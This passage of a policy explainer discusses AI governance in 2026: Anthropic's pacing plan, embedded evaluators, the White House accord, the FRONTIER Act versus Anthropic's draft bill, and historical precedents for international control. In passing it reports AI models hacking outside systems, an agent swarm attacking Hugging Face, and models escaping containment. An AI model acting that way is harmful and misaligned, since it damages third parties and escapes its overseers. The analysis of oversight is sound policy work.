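2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
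3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other developers. It did not promise in September to slow down alone.

Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Banking also shows the idea's limits. Federal Reserve supervisors had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but had not made the bank fix them before it collapsed in March 2023, when 31 of their findings were still unresolved. Amodei's evaluators would have even less power, since they could report a dangerous step but not forbid it.

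### Evaluators inside Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving employee-like access in October. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating the company, and Hugging Face is in early talks to do so. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. In Japan, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the METR team has six members, with company computers, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

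Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can remove confidential evidence, as it did in November. METR had the right to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions.

This arrangement hardly slows useful products, and outsiders with such deep access are more likely to discover a secret loyalty or an undisclosed lead. But it is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

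### Reactions, and a lawsuit

Several heads of rival companies supported Amodei. Musk called him "right", and Altman said standards were "not at a place" to continue, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Trump objected that a slowdown would let China catch up, and said "whoever wins AI, wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

The Chinese foreign ministry was no more receptive. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fearmongering and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that his plan would keep their country behind.

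In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't itself limit anything, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years after setting up theirs in 1963.

The second step of the plan almost immediately faced a challenge under competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

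Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that plaintiffs must offer facts suggesting that competitors agreed, because companies can behave alike without agreeing to. An actual agreement to limit training would be easier to challenge in court, and the court might not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

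A law setting the limit would avoid most of this problem, and companies are free to lobby for one together. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that relies on the companies to police themselves, with some checks by outside evaluators. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did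 not say who might sit on it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who saw the danger but no one who could make the executives heed them. The accord's outside evaluators would help only if their warnings had consequences.

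By early December, the three steps of Amodei's plan had got this far:

| Step | What had happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR was working inside Anthropic, and six companies had promised to use outside auditors or evaluators | A legal duty, and a power to stop a model |
| Coordination among democracies | OpenAI and Anthropic had published data on their pretraining loss and discussed using it for common limits | An agreed limit |
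| Global coordination | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China | Any limit that both countries accepted |

Sharing the data on loss is a real concession, because developers rarely disclose such information. Kaplan wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures and that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But each company would still adopt a limit on its own and decide for itself whether it had met the conditions for exceeding it.

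### The charge that Anthropic is unsafe

In November Amodei proposed putting the plan into law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader rules on the pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily.

Many critics doubt that Anthropic is fit to write such rules. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers complain that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers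 to people who want AI developed faster, and included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

In his November essay, Amodei responds to much the same charge. He concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it also has more influence over its rivals' standards. For instance, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

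Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". In his view, the company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. Amodei's promise to stop is also hard to rely on, because Anthropic would decide for itself when the condition had been met, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

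### Who may evaluate a model, and who may block it

The American government already tests some models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements to do so with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump's June executive order provides for a 30-day review period. An earlier draft set it at 90 days, but Trump delayed signing after investors and Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

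Two proposed laws would go further. One is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company said the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June. The other is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The comparison below draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

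| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate? | Anyone who registers with the Commerce Department | Organisations that the department has licensed as competent and independent of the industry |
| Who may block a model? | A federal court, if the department asks it to | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What must the danger be? | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Much the same |
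| How does a court review the decision? | It decides every question afresh | It can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or unlawful |

Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act discourages lax audits by revoking an evaluator's licence if a model it has verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless the evaluator had found the fault and the developer failed to fix it.

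The FRONTIER Act also sets a standard for evaluators to apply. A developer must reduce the risk of catastrophe until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the size and probability of both. Applying this standard depends on the question Jones and Bostrom dispute, which the Act leaves open. An evaluator who counts longer lives for people now alive could approve a system that an evaluator who counts future generations would reject. Unless the department settled the question in its regulations, each evaluator would have to decide it privately.

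Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order a developer to suspend training, release or internal use of a model. An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and in an emergency the Secretary need not give warning. The first order lasts at most 45 days, during which the developer can demand a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The civil fine of up to $10 million a day is a weaker deterrent, since a full year of fines would total about $3.7 billion, under 1% of the $417 billion that Anthropic has committed to future leases.

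Blocking a model would take much longer under Anthropic's draft, because the department would have to persuade a judge first. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out, not the harm of leaving it alone. A swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepared their arguments.

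There is still a good reason to involve a judge. A Secretary who could shut down any developer overnight might use a safety order to punish one that had refused a military contract. The government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June, and the company has also fought with the Department of War. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. The FRONTIER Act limits abuse by requiring written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and eventual court review. A compromise could keep the immediate 45-day order but require a judge to approve anything longer.

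Neither bill does much about a government that becomes the single controller. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an order could not be based on that activity. Both bills would override some state laws on frontier AI, which would remove a possible check on the federal government. Anthropic has since called its draft's wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, and Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

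Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But it would not let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. The FRONTIER Act would, although officials could only raise its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. As algorithms improved, new models that were equally capable but needed less computation would therefore fall outside the law.

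The act may also come too late or lack the resources it needs. Developers would have a year to publish their safety plans, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. Most of the work would fall to a new official, chosen by the Secretary without Senate confirmation, who would have six months to write the main regulations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill as introduced omits the $100 million a year and the special pay for technical experts that an earlier draft authorised.

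Most users and companies would still get the benefits of AI under either bill. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, emphasised this protection for start-ups in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill went to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it and was still there in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

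### A government project, alone or with allies

Some proposals would have governments build the most capable systems themselves. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would end up running such a project, perhaps as a joint venture with AI developers and cloud companies.

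A single national project could pause before a dangerous step more easily than competing companies could, since no domestic rival would overtake it. Its designers could publish the rules the models must obey, let private companies sell the results, and add an inspectorate with the power to halt training. But the inspectorate would need to be independent. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 after years of complaints that it put promotion first. If the head of an AGI project and its chief inspector both answered to the president, a president who wanted to misuse the project could replace them both.

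An allied partnership would spread control among several governments, while private companies did much of the work of building and selling the models. Companies that wanted customers would have a reason to turn the models into useful products. It would be hard to make sure that the strongest member kept its promises. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to work together on the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that largely cut Britain off. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

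The smaller partners in an AGI project would therefore need leverage that the United States couldn't take away. Each could keep a copy of the model, though every copy would be another target for thieves. The partners could instead divide the digital keys, so that nobody could run or retrain the model without several governments' consent. The Netherlands and Japan would also have leverage as long as chip factories needed their machines.

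### Intelsat as a model

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought cites as a precedent, also shows how members can limit the power of the strongest one. The United States was far ahead in the technology and began with about 61% of the votes. Major decisions required the American share plus at least 12.5 percentage points, so the United States needed support from other members. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped each member's share of the votes at 40%.

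Intelsat spread its benefits widely. It carried television pictures of the 1969 Moon landing around the world, and its membership grew from 11 countries to more than 100. Members paid roughly in proportion to their use of the system, which let poorer countries join cheaply. It also started quickly, because the founders postponed the hardest arguments about voting until the satellites were working.

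The United States had good reasons to share power over satellites, because an international telephone service is useless without foreign ground stations and customers. An AGI project would need other countries for its chips, at least at first, but perhaps not for much else. Once it could do without those countries, it would have little reason to accept a cap on its votes, so postponing the argument about voting would be much riskier for AGI than it was for satellites. The smaller members should settle the permanent rules before the project succeeds, while it still needs their help.

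Intelsat also did not need to stop anyone else from building a satellite network. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, which did not harm Intelsat's members. If China stayed out of a joint AGI project and built its own, the members would still be in a race, though with fewer competitors.

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to place a dangerous technology under one authority began in March 1946, with a report for the US State Department by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone would fail, because a country could secretly divert material from its power stations to bombs. They proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while countries used safer materials under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because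 anyone else caught mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. The agency would spread its plants among many countries so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those in its territory.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Security Council could not adopt it without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

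The plan would have kept nuclear power available and could have stopped secret bomb-making early, and spreading out the plants was a sensible precaution against a single controller. It failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would give up an advantage first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs, and trust an agency in which America's friends would probably have had a majority. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in 1945.

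A treaty on AI would face the same timing problem, because Chinese leaders might insist on catching up before any freeze, as the Soviet Union effectively did. Negotiators could reduce the problem by having both countries make concessions in small, matching steps, such as declaring and then disconnecting equal numbers of chips.

Governments eventually settled for a weaker system. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects national nuclear programmes without owning them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 required most countries to accept these inspections. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. But the states that already had bombs kept them, and a comparable system for AI would leave the leading powers free to build superintelligence.

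### Dividing control among several bodies

The remaining approach is to make sure that no single body builds AI, approves it and decides how long its own powers last. How well this works depends on how the overseers vote. Suppose three independent bodies examine every new model, and each objects to 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

| Rule for blocking a model | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
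|---|---|---|
| Any one body can block it | 99% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 90% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 51% | 0.1% |

The first rule suits systems that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. The second suits ordinary products, for which a 27% chance of losing something useful would be too high. The rules also differ in how easily someone could abuse them. If any one body can block a model, a government needs to control only one to hold back a company it dislikes, but it must control all three to push through a dangerous system of its own. The figures are too optimistic if the bodies all rely on the same evidence, such as the developer's own tests, because the bodies would tend to make the same mistakes.

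An overseer's formal independence is also easy to lose. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to take most official actions. An AI overseer would be safer if its members had fixed terms, different institutions appointed them, and its budget didn't depend on the government of the day.

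Public AI infrastructure can give such overseers, and researchers generally, computers that no AI company controls. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, and Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, an open-weight model they released in 2025. These projects train experts and support useful research, but they are small. Isambard-AI has roughly 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Outsiders could use a public system of that size to help test a frontier model, but not to build a rival to it. A much larger system would be a better counterweight to the companies, though it would also give more power to the state that owned it.

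Sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless legislators renew it, address the fear that emergency controls will become permanent. Their record is mixed. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005, but later made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which let investigators collect business records, lapsed in 2020 after several renewals.

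Who renews a power matters as much as when it expires. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce renews the Secretary's own orders, so a determined official could keep a model off the market for years, 90 days at a time, with only a fairly deferential court to check the decision. Requiring a vote in Congress after the second renewal would make that harder. A ban on superintelligence that ended automatically would carry the opposite risk, since development could resume merely because legislators were deadlocked. A safer design would let the inspectors' most intrusive powers expire on schedule but keep the ban in force until legislators voted to lift it.
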